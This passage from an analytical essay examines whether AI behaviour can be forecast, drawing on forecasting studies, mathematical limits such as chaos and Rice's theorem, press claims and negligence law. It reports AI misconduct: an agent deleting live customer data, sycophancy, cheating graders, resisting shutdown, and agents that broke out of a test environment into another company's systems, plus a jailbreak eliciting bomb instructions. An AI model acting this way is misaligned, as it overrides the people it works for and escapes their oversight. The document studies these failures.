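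These profiles would help a shop find out whether a chatbot can work out a complicated refund. They are less useful for predicting whether it will flatter the customer, which depends more on its tendencies than on its ability. The researchers suggest that others could add scales for such tendencies.

Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, instead trained a predictor on a model's own runs. They used two small models that write out their reasoning, and studied whether the model would give the same answer again and how much the answer depended on each part of the input. To measure this, they ran the model ten times on every question, and ten more times on each version with one part removed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results from a single run.

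For one of the two models, Qwen3.5-2B, the predictions of repeatability had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured values. The correlation was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning without special training. On the second question, the trained copy scored 0.65, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6. The trained copy used less than a ten-thousandth of their computing power.

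The reasoning evidently contains clues to a model's future answers that even a very capable reader misses. But the predictors did not work well on types of problem absent from their training. Their correlation for repeatability on those problems was between 0.01 and 0.24, and further training on the new problems raised it to between 0.19 and 0.54. A developer would need to train such a predictor on the tasks that matter and then test it on them. If it works, a company can flag doubtful answers without repeating every question, though an answer that a model gives every time may still be wrong.

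Some aspects of behaviour become easier to predict as models improve. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and made 16 different requests about each case. One asked for a probability, another asked whether to test the patient, and others offered bets. From a model's answers to some requests, the researchers inferred a single probability that the model assigned to the disease, then used it to predict the model's other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less consistent. The finding covers decisions about one yes-or-no question at a time, so it provides little evidence about longer tasks.

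### Long tasks for agents

An agent's task can involve hundreds of commands, and the result of each one affects what the agent does next. To replay such a task, a developer has to reproduce the files, websites and other programs as they were at the time, including any that failed. Giving an unreleased model access to the real systems would be risky, because it could delete or leak something during the test.

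Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the company's agent Codex. The imitating model had the tools' original outputs, a copy of the code from that date, a collection of earlier tool outputs and read-only network access. The researchers showed a judge a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked it to pick the real one. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

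This makes realistic replays of agent tasks look feasible. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its rates of misconduct were also close to the real ones. But that tests only the simulation. The researchers also made forecasts for GPT-5.5 but didn't report how those forecasts compared with its conduct after release, so the evidence for accurate forecasts is much stronger for chat than for agents.

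Experiments with public data support the same conclusion. Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The results for ordinary chat were surprisingly good given the age of the conversations. But for the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges, so it contains few situations in which a model could misbehave in these ways.

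The behaviour of other models is also a less reliable guide to how an agent will behave. In experiments by Blandfort and Pawar, it predicted very well which situations would lead a model to cheat its grader (a correlation of 0.89), but it did not help predict which customer-service tasks would lead an agent to break company policy (−0.09), because the models differed more on those tasks. Predictors that saw the exact test materials saw only the start of each agent task, and much of what goes wrong may depend on what happens later.

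For a company like PocketOS, this means a developer might forecast quite well how often a new model will give customers abusive replies, but have much less idea how often it will delete their data.

### Misbehaviour nobody listed

A rate forecast needs a list of behaviours to count, and the list may be incomplete. An automated search of replayed conversations can add to it before release, as with calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. They searched real conversations after the release and found none. This conclusion assumes that the search would have detected any new kind that appeared at least ten times. It also covers only behaviour that the model used for the search would label as misaligned. Each of OpenAI's goblin metaphors was harmless on its own, so such a search might well have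 missed them.

Developers can keep looking for unexpected behaviour once a model is in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user became more upset, frustrated or discouraged, then consider whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to deliver work that it could not do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user who had felt an earthquake asked where it was centred, and ChatGPT insisted on details of a different earthquake.

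Without being told which faults to look for, the searching models also picked out known differences between versions, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o's. More capable models were better at the task, so the search should improve as models do. But it starts from unhappy users, so it may miss faults that users like, such as the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which many presumably enjoyed.

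Searching live conversations also finds a problem only after someone has encountered it. One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether it should clear a few cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which the user meant, and wrote code that removed the rows. The problem came to light when the user ran the code and complained that all the data was gone.

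## Whether mathematics rules out prediction

Larger tests and more realistic simulations should improve developers' forecasts. Some writers think mathematics limits how far forecasts can improve, because it makes the behaviour of AI systems unpredictable in principle. They rely on several different results, each of which limits a different kind of forecast.

### Exact rules and failed forecasts

A frozen model at temperature zero follows fixed rules, but knowing the rules of a process isn't always enough to predict its result. A simple calculation shows why. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 4x(1 − x), and repeats. If x starts at 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.5376 and about 0.9943, and no step is random.

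Now suppose a forecaster knows the starting number only to ten decimal places, so her error is about one part in ten billion. As Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, explain, the error roughly doubles with each step:

error after n steps ≈ 10^−10 × 2^n

After 33 steps the error is about 0.86, and since x is always between 0 and 1, the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value ten billion times more precisely extends the forecast by only another 33 steps. Mathematicians call systems like this chaotic.

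A formula can calculate step n directly, but it doesn't help, because it also multiplies the error in the starting number by 2^n. When Angelidis and colleagues calculated with 500 digits, the step-by-step method was off by more than 0.01 after 1,656 steps, and the direct formula after 1,659.

Rates are still easy to forecast. From almost any starting number, x will spend about 20% of a long run below 0.1, though nobody can say whether it will be below 0.1 at step 1,000. A forecaster who knows the exact starting number and never rounds can also predict the exact path. The researchers did this by calculating with exact fractions in an equivalent system, and their error never exceeded one part in ten billion over 10,000 steps. Long-range forecasts fail only when the rule is sensitive and the numbers are imprecise.

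### How far text generation is chaotic

A language model also feeds each output back in as part of the next input. But its developer can know the input exactly, because it is a string of tokens, while a weather forecaster can never measure the whole atmosphere. With software that runs the same way each time, she can reproduce even a very long text. In practice, small errors come from servers rounding numbers differently, or from customers wording a prompt slightly differently than she did in testing.

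Many of these errors disappear when the software picks a token, because a tiny change in the scores usually leaves the same token with the highest score. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied this in a small reasoning model at temperature zero by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt's tokens and comparing the resulting texts. In about 90% of pairs, the texts were identical at first, and the difference inside the model sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged.

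The researchers regard this sensitivity as a sign of chaos. But the difference grew in sudden jumps that a smooth exponential curve fitted poorly, so there is no equivalent of the 33-step limit. When they restricted how far back the model could look, some pairs never separated, because enough identical tokens had accumulated to push the altered prompt out of the model's view.

Jones (2026) examined what happens without this protection in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*. The software fed back an average of all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of picking one. Depending on the settings, the model either fell into a repeating loop of text or behaved chaotically. In the smallest model, changing only how the server batched requests altered the text in 173 of 192 chaotic runs but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. So a language model can greatly amplify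 rounding errors when nothing removes them. Jones points out that ordinary text generation is a different system.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, says that nobody has measured how fast errors grow in ordinary generation. Farid also warns that theorems about chaos don't carry over directly to language models, partly because the text a model reads gets longer with every token and so never returns to an earlier state.

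The same branch of mathematics can also help with prediction. Small models at low temperatures often get stuck repeating a phrase. Suppose the repeated token scores 5 points above the only likely alternative. At temperature 1, the chance of leaving the loop at that token is about 0.7% (roughly e^−5), and at temperature 0.5 it is about 0.005% (e^−10). Farid used this relationship to calculate how likely two older families of models were to leave such loops. The gap in scores grew as a loop continued and then levelled off. A developer can therefore estimate how long loops will last without knowing which token will end one.

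### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Other arguments concern the limits on what a computer program can determine about other programs. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever.

The proof starts by supposing that such a checker exists. We could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker's answer is "stops", D runs for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever the checker's answer is, so the checker is wrong about at least one program.

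Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to nearly every question about what programs do, rather than how their code is written. The only exceptions are questions with the same answer for all programs. For example, suppose we had a perfect method for telling whether a program will ever print a certain forbidden sentence. We could then take any program, suppress everything it prints, and add a final line that prints the sentence. The altered program would print it only if the original stops, so our method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

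These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for every program. A method can still be right about many programs and give no answer for the rest. The theorems also don't make any particular program unpredictable. For example, a program that only prints "hello" will clearly stop.

It is also easy to find out whether a program stops within a million steps, by running it for that many. The halting problem is unsolvable only because there is no limit on how long a program may run. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) overlooks this when it argues from Turing's result, and from Gödel's theorems about the limits of proof, that sufficiently powerful AI will show "irreducible and unpredictable behavior". The theorems show that no general method can answer some questions about such systems, but whether a chatbot will get the next refund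 question right is not one of them.

Some researchers doubt that Rice's theorem covers the traits people worry about. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that the theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent, contained or moral.

### Models that always stop

A deployed language model does a limited amount of computation. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations and then stops. A model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so the software cuts it off after a set number of tokens. An agent runs the model repeatedly in another loop, which could also go on for ever, but a limit on the number of rounds prevents this.

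If the inputs also have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a developer could in principle check them all. In practice there are too many to check, which is a different obstacle from the undecidability that Turing proved. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible messages of just 20 tokens, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Melo and colleagues suggest a way to make guarantees about an AI system's answers without predicting the model. A second program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default, so the system never gives an answer the checker would reject. But it is difficult to write a checker that recognises every bad answer.

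The published version of their paper has a bolder title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that this solves less than it seems to. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, though in the worst case doing so may take an impractical amount of computing. But he argues that no general method can certify a safety property for all finite systems at once, or tell whether a property that holds now will survive the next change in a system that can rewrite itself.

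That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to certify an AI system once and then let it redesign itself indefinitely. It matters less for frozen models, because the developer can test each new version before releasing it. When versions change more often, as with Cursor's coding model, the developer has less time to test each one.

Another kind of result depends on what the predictor can use. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, consider how many mistakes a model will make when it responds to requests it should restrict. They show that someone whose only access is through in-context learning, which means putting examples in the prompt, can be provably unable to approximate this number. They see this as an advantage because attackers may be unable to predict how to break the model's safeguards. A developer also has access to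 the weights and the training data, among other things, so the result doesn't show that she would be unable to approximate the number too.

### When the only way is to run it

Some calculations have shortcuts. For example, we can multiply 2 by a million instead of adding it a million times. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram argued in 2002 that many systems have no such shortcut, so the quickest way to learn what they will do is to go through every step. He called this computational irreducibility.

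One of Wolfram's examples is a row of black and white squares that produces a new row beneath it. The colour of each new square depends on the three squares above it. If the middle and right squares are both white, the new square is the same colour as the left one. Otherwise, it is the opposite colour. When the first row contains a single black square, the column beneath that square looks random. Wolfram found no way to work out the column's colour in row one million except by calculating the rows before it.

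This differs from chaos, as in the earlier calculation with 4x(1 − x), where a shortcut existed but imprecise starting numbers made it useless. With the squares, we know the starting row exactly and can predict any later row perfectly, but only by computing every row before it.

Even if language models are irreducible in this sense, developers can run a model before release to see what it does. But they can run it only on the inputs they have, and customers will write most of theirs later. An agent's inputs also include what other programs send back, such as Railway's responses in the PocketOS case.

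Irreducibility is also about exact results, and a rough answer may be available sooner. The small predictor that Zhou and colleagues built could pick out many of GPT-3's likely failures without running GPT-3. That may be precise enough for someone deciding whether to send a question to an employee.

### Predicting something more intelligent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, bases his argument on intelligence instead. In Mind Matters' *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?*, he defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even if we know its goals. He then offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the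 system. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so he concludes that nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

Chess makes the argument appealing. If you could predict every move of a much stronger opponent, you could play those moves yourself, so your opponent would not be much stronger than you. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would make on each turn. A player may be unable to predict even a strictly deterministic program, as the philosopher Martin Stokhof (2021) remarks in *Unpredictability* about Kasparov and an earlier machine, Deep Thought.

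However, a person can predict a system's decisions without being able to make them unaided. Even an engineer who played chess badly could usually have learned Deep Blue's move in advance by giving a copy of it the same position and the same amount of time. Yampolskiy could reply, correctly, that the engineer and her copy together are as good at chess as Deep Blue, but then his argument applies only to people working without the system and not to its developers, who have it.

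The argument also rules out only predicting every decision an AI system makes, so some decisions may still be predictable. A beginner can often foresee a grandmaster's move when there is only one sensible way to recapture a queen, but she can't foresee moves that require more skill than she has.

Yampolskiy's argument also depends on the system being smarter than the people predicting it. Today's best models have proved theorems that mathematicians could not, yet they still make mistakes on simple questions about pictures. The argument may apply to the proofs, but it can't explain the mistakes. Superior intelligence also doesn't explain most of the surprises that have troubled developers so far, such as OpenAI's models mentioning goblins or a model deleting a customer's database.

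The weaker chess player can also predict something important, which is that she will probably lose. The standard formula for chess ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The stronger player can expect 76% of the points when the players' ratings differ by 200, 91% when they differ by 400 and 99% when they differ by 800. The result therefore becomes easier to forecast as the gap widens, even though individual moves become harder to foresee.

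Yampolskiy accepts that we can make some predictions about AI, and says this means we can still make it safer. He also concedes that his conclusion does not rule out better-than-random statistical forecasts. He says Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win, "and win it did". Predicting that it would succeed also required a good estimate of its strength, since an earlier version had lost to Kasparov in 1996.

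Forecasting results is harder outside chess. A chess program has a known goal and can make only legal moves, and how it wins matters little to its opponent. A company that asks an agent to cut costs cares a lot about how the agent does it. As Yampolskiy points out, most ways of reaching a goal have unwanted side effects, and we may not know a system's goal precisely. He concludes that perfectly safe AI will always be impossible. His argument is a good reason not to rely on foreseeing every step a very capable system takes. But it doesn't rule out preventing a particular harm, because an access token that doesn't permit deletion will stop even a very capable agent from using it to delete data.

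### Ruling out every method

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised a more general objection in July 2025. Showing that something is predictable takes only one method that works, but showing that it is unpredictable requires ruling out every possible method, including ones that nobody has invented. An experiment in which one method fails is far from enough to show unpredictability.

Recht thinks mathematical proofs of unpredictability are often weak for a similar reason: they depend on assumptions that someone else can change. For example, the simplest kind of neural network can't learn to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, but it can if the researcher adds another layer or supplies one extra number calculated from the inputs.

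Competitions are better evidence, since many people try many methods. In one, hundreds of researchers used detailed records of children and their families to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple benchmark. But Recht notes that missing data or badly chosen outcomes could explain the poor results. He says he doesn't know what evidence would be enough to show that an outcome is unpredictable.

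The objection fits the measure of unpredictability in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, because adding more predictors can only lower a system's unpredictability score or leave it unchanged. For example, leading AI models failed to forecast the effects of training data, which might have suggested that nobody could, until Chen and colleagues' auditing system did better.

Recht's objection is weaker against true randomness, which no method can predict better than the probabilities allow. Turing's proof also rules out any method that works for all possible programs, but developers seldom need one.

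### Which forecasts the results limit

| Result | Forecast it limits | Forecast it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | The exact state many steps ahead, from an imprecise start | The exact state from an exact start, and long-run rates |
| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | Right answers about every program from a single method | Answers about a particular program, or about a run of limited length |
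| Computational irreducibility | The exact result in less time than the system takes | Approximate results, and exact ones for inputs that are available in advance |
| Yampolskiy's argument | Every decision of a smarter system, by a person without a copy of it | Obvious decisions, likely results and rates |

Suppose a company wants to know whether its coding agent will ever delete live data. Testing can't provide a guarantee that covers every future instruction and every file the agent might find, because there are far too many cases. But none of these mathematical results prevents the company from estimating whether the rate is nearer one session in a thousand or one in ten thousand. The errors in measured forecasts of such rates had more ordinary causes.

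## What journalists, companies and lawyers claim

People who publicly call AI unpredictable seldom mention rates. They are usually talking about whole systems, and it can be hard to tell which forecast they think is impossible. This matters most in court, where a company may try to avoid paying for an injury by arguing that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Claims in the press

*AI's scariest mystery*, published by the American news site Axios in July 2023, said that the people who build AI "often can't predict or explain their systems' behavior" and called this common knowledge in the industry. It quoted Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, who had written that how and why these models work isn't clear even to the scientists and programmers who build them.

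Axios supported the claim with three quite different facts. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question. They involve up to trillions of variables, which makes it hard to trace where a particular answer came from. Four researchers had also just shown that the major chatbots would explain how to make a bomb if the user added some extra code to the request.

Developers add the randomness on purpose, and the article itself describes the temperature setting that controls it. Setting the temperature to zero would leave just as many variables and make the answers no easier to explain. The extra code is a case of input sensitivity, found by people looking for a weakness. The article concluded from this that developers can't build guardrails that will hold unless they can predict exactly how a system will respond to a new prompt. That is a fair worry about safeguards trained into the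 model, because they have to work on prompts nobody has tried. The argument is less convincing for safeguards outside the model. A filter that recognises bomb instructions in a finished answer doesn't have to predict the answer, though attackers can look for ways past the filter too.

In March 2024, MIT Technology Review's *Nobody knows how AI works* blamed the "weird behavior" of AI products on the fact that nobody knows exactly how or why deep learning (training networks with many layers) works. For example, a model trained on mathematics problems in English and then on French literature can learn to solve mathematics problems in French, which classical statistics doesn't explain.

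The gap is real but has little to do with the failures in the article. Google's image generator had produced pictures of Black popes and female Nazi soldiers because Google had overcorrected for bias. A tester who asked for a few historical figures would probably have noticed the problem. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot had invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. Nobody could have predicted which policy the chatbot would invent, but language models were already notorious for making things up.

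Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who was working at OpenAI at the time, said that AI researchers often compare the state of their field to physics around the time of Einstein's theory of relativity. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because engineers in 1900 could use tests of steel to calculate how much weight a bridge would bear, even though they had no good theory of the atom.

Axios also quoted Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, who had written on Twitter that "the blackboxness of neural networks is vastly exaggerated". He thought researchers already had excellent tools for examining how models work, but that culture and funding held them back, because people think building things is cooler than understanding them and funding goes to companies instead of research on AI's effects on society. Other critics suspected that "we don't know how it works" was a convenient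 way for companies to avoid accountability.

Narayanan was talking about opacity. If he was right, developers could explain more of their models' mistakes than they admit, but they might still be unable to predict the next one. His account of the obstacles also looks incomplete now, because more money and prestige for this research have evidently not been enough. VandeHei and Allen (2026) write in their Axios column *Behind the Curtain* that every leading lab has a team that tries to find out what its own AI is doing. Google DeepMind has released a large open set of tools for looking inside models. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was getting "really hard" and would need new techniques.

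VandeHei and Allen make a broader claim, that the leading minds in AI admit they "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". Part of their evidence is a quote from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI. But Altman was writing about what AI will do to the world, which could be uncertain even if developers knew exactly how often a model makes mistakes.

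Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, gave a more careful description. He said developers are much less able to design a model's specific behaviours than they are with traditional software, and are instead "sort of growing it". This fits what is known about training. It also leaves room for forecasts, because a gardener who can't choose where each leaf will grow may still know roughly how tall the plant will get, though she'd be less sure with a variety nobody has grown before.

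### What a system wants

When Stuart Russell said that designers have no idea what their system wants, he was referring to its goals. He told Ruwitch that developers train a model to be an imitation human, and that neither he nor they know which objectives it has afterwards.

Russell thinks nobody can know a model's objectives, but he expects this general kind of failure, and the deletion of a company's database did not surprise him. He compared AI systems to the genie who grants wishes so literally that the third wish is always to undo the first two. He also thinks some generalisations about models' motives are possible, since some models have tried to avoid being shut down. In Ruwitch's paraphrase, AI systems are "like people" in being extremely complex and ultimately unpredictable.

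Developers can make useful forecasts of a model's misbehaviour without knowing its goals, as long as the future resembles the past. OpenAI did this by replaying old conversations. Similarly, a car insurer doesn't know what its customers want, but it can forecast fairly well how many of them will crash next year. Not knowing a model's goals matters much more when a developer gives it new powers. If she doesn't know whether an agent deleted files because it was confused or because it disregarded its instructions, she can't predict what it will do with access to a bank account.

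"No idea" is a little too strong, because researchers have ruled out some explanations of alarming behaviour by changing a model's instructions and checking whether the behaviour continued.

Ruwitch also spoke to Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, about a test of which pictures AI systems prefer. The systems liked pictures of happy children, as many people would. But when the researchers had them create the most satisfying picture possible, the result looked like television static. Hausenloy takes this as a sign that nobody knows how the models work. The test also shows that a description of a model's preferences can be right about ordinary pictures but completely wrong about one designed to produce an extreme response.

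### Models outside their test environments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that some of their models had left test environments and broken into other computer systems. In the July incident that VandeHei and Allen describe, OpenAI gave its agents a coding benchmark to solve, and they attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was outside the intended scope, but it continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

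The particular act seems to have surprised OpenAI, which slowed its most advanced training while it improved security. This kind of event was less surprising. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), an article on negligence law published three months earlier, cites existing warnings that agents might find unintended shortcuts to their goals or override their guardrails. A United Nations advisory body warned of "loss of human control over autonomous agents" in 2024. A company that confines a model during tests has presumably also considered that the model might do harm elsewhere.

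OpenAI apparently lacked a good estimate of how likely its agents were to try this and how likely its barriers were to fail. The remedy is to test the barriers harder and strengthen them. A company that had never thought of the danger would first have to search more widely for ways its models could go wrong.

The incident was also hard to explain afterwards. According to VandeHei and Allen, there was so much evidence that the outside investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves described as often unreliable.

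### The European Commission's "lack of predictability"

Officials have also used one term for several problems. In 2022, the European Commission published an impact assessment for a proposed directive on liability for harm involving AI. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, by the legal scholar Daria Kim (2023), shows that the Commission gave several reasons for AI's "lack of predictability". Some systems keep learning from the inputs they receive in use. Systems based on data have "probabilistic behaviour", because the data usually don't represent all possible scenarios. And even a small change in the input can lead to an unpredictable result.

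Continued learning is the least common of these problems in language models, because most of them are frozen between releases. If a system does keep learning, test results may be out of date within days. Gaps in the data and input sensitivity also affect frozen systems, but a developer can investigate both before release and expect the findings to hold until someone changes the system or people start using it differently.

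"Probabilistic" is also a misleading word for the effect of gaps in the data. Suppose a frozen image classifier has never seen photographs from a certain type of camera. It may misread one, but it will misread that photograph the same way every time. The developer is uncertain about which photographs it will misread, and can reduce that uncertainty by testing the classifier on some of them.

The Commission mainly feared that continuous adaptation could make it impossible for victims to prove that a person's fault had led to a harmful output. If the system is frozen and the company has kept the input and settings, an expert can rerun the case and change one condition at a time. If the system has since learned from other users, the expert needs a copy from the day of the accident.

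The proposed directive would have made it easier for victims to get such information. Courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output if, for example, the defendant had broken certain safety requirements. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. Both measures are sensible responses to a shortage of evidence, and victims might need them just as much if the system were perfectly predictable.

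### Human choices and deterministic machines

Kim objects to describing AI as autonomous and unpredictable. She fears that lawmakers who accept this description will overlook ways to prevent harm, and that courts will fail to hold the right people liable. Her concern is plausible, since in 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. By 2020 it had changed its mind, reasoning that someone has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with an AI system that causes harm.

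Her argument begins with a self-driving car that leaves the road. The car applied a fixed calculation to its current input, using the values of its parameters (weights). Those values came from the type of model, the training data and the learning algorithm, all of which people chose. The car could not have decided to ignore its programming. If the developers set the training software to minimise a certain measure of error, it did so.

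Randomness doesn't break this chain of causes. Kim, Alber and colleagues, in *Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law* (2022), explain that software usually produces its "random" numbers by a rule such as this one:

next number = remainder of (a × last number + c) after division by m

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 7, the first result is the remainder when 5 × 7 + 3 = 38 is divided by 16, which is 6. The next three are 1, 8 and 11. Anyone who uses the same seed and constants will get the same list. A developer who carefully records the code, the seed and the other conditions can also reproduce a model.

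Many people may contribute to a harmful output, including those who selected the data, trained the model, built it into a product and used that product. In Kim's view, people still control AI, though that control is dispersed among them. This makes it harder to decide who should pay, but courts have dealt with similar problems. For example, when a brick falls on a passer-by, the causes may include gravity, a flaw in the building and the route the victim chose.

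Suppose a faulty diagnosis costs a patient €100,000. The evidence makes it 60% likely that the developer's data caused the error and 40% likely that the hospital's settings did. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the developer pays the full €100,000, because its data more likely than not caused the error. Under proportional liability, the developer pays €60,000 and the hospital €40,000. A court can apply either rule without treating the AI system as a separate actor.

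This is a strong argument about responsibility. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins because people chose to reward playful writing, and the PocketOS agent could delete live data because people designed a token that allowed it.

Kim and colleagues claim that the output of machine learning is predictable. They argue that developers know the task and the procedure in advance, and that a person could in principle do all the calculations by hand. In their view, values that people can work out themselves can't be called unpredictable.

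They concede that this would take prohibitively long. For a model with 100 billion weights, each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight. Someone who did one of these operations every ten seconds, without stopping, would need more than 60,000 years to work out the first token. A computer can do it in a fraction of a second, but both methods involve running the model. To forecast an output, a developer needs to know something about it before the model is run, and she can't work out what it will be just from knowing that the calculation is deterministic.

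The paper's other technical claims are only partly true. According to the paper, a good training setup produces quite similar models whatever the random starting weights. That is true of average scores, but models with the same average can still differ on unusual inputs, as the 50 image classifiers trained from different seeds did.

The claim that developers know the task in advance also fits the paper's subject, patents, better than it fits agents. One of the paper's examples is an antenna that NASA engineers designed with an algorithm modelled on evolution. It had an odd, organic-looking shape that an expert would probably not have produced. The engineers knew what the antenna was for, and only its shape was a surprise. A coding agent's task is much less clearly defined, and the developer may not know what the agent will be connected to.

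In the later article, Kim accepts that AI systems can have effects their developers did not intend, and attributes most of the uncertainty to the environment. A motorway is less predictable than a private garden, so automated driving calls for more precautions than automated lawn-mowing. The environment does explain much of the uncertainty, but a system that is no longer being trained can also fail in normal surroundings, on inputs that were rare or missing in its training data.

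*The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) discusses a fatal accident in 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. US investigators said the system had not recognised a jaywalking pedestrian. People cross roads like this every day, so the developers could have foreseen that the car would meet jaywalkers and tested it on them.

Rane then imagines a narrower gap in the training data, which would include jaywalkers but none with red hair. Kim would still be right that people caused the accident, because the developers would have chosen the data. But the developers could have known the street, the code and every weight without suspecting that hair colour mattered.

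### Designed to be unpredictable, or never investigated

Some legal scholars think unpredictability could defeat negligence claims. Abungu cites Yavar Bathaee, who asked how the law can expect a reasonable person to foresee what an AI system will do if its developers can't. Abungu and Rane both think, for different reasons, that unpredictability shouldn't protect developers.

Abungu argues that developers create unpredictability through "abstraction choices", meaning decisions about what to specify and what to leave out. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify a measure of success, such as a reward in reinforcement learning, and let training determine how the model achieves it. They could use simpler models, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can follow,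 but they prefer large networks because these are more accurate. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability by citing unpredictability that they created.

Abungu considers the objection that unpredictability is intrinsic to systems this complex. He calls it persuasive but incomplete, since adopting such systems is also a choice. He admits, though, that these design decisions are why the technology works as it does. Nobody has built a decision tree that can hold a conversation or repair software, so for many products the only real choice is whether to offer them at all. That choice may be enough for the law to hold a company responsible, just as a quarry owner is responsible for deciding to blast even though all explosives are dangerous.

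The argument is too broad to explain what has surprised developers. Simple models can also fail in unexpected places, and some of the surprises came more from missing tests than from the type of model. OpenAI, for example, could have caught GPT-4o's flattery before release by testing for it, without changing the kind of network it used.

Rane begins with the people who encounter AI, such as customers and pedestrians. People are fairly good at predicting each other because they share a biology and many experiences, and can imagine what others are thinking. The same habit misleads them when a chatbot sounds human. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, Claude stocked tungsten cubes, which no human in charge of a vending machine would do. Rane concludes that the law should not expect the people who encounter AI to foresee what it will do.

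After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but in 2025 a jury held Tesla partly liable. Even drivers who watch the road may realise too late that they need to take over if they don't know in which situations the software tends to fail.

Developers are in a better position, because they can test a system, examine its training data and look inside it. They also know from experience that it will surprise them, so Rane calls its behavior "foreseeably unforeseeable". She finds it paradoxical that the people who could investigate have little incentive to do so. She therefore wants courts to presume that an AI system's conduct falls outside what people would expect from a human. Developers could rebut this presumption with evidence, such as independent tests on a representative sample of the situations in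 which people use the system.

She gets some technical matters wrong. She describes nondeterminism as an unavoidable result of the chips, but changes to the software can remove it. She also writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish tests of how their models might go wrong, although all three have published some. These mistakes don't undermine her main argument, and the published tests even support it, because they show how much a developer can find out.

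The incentive Rane proposes is less certain to work. She expects a carmaker to publish results showing that its cars don't always avoid pedestrians, because others could then more easily foresee the danger, which would make the carmaker less responsible. But a victim's lawyer could use the same results to prove that the carmaker knew of the danger and sold the cars anyway. To encourage testing, courts would have to give companies credit for acting on what they found.

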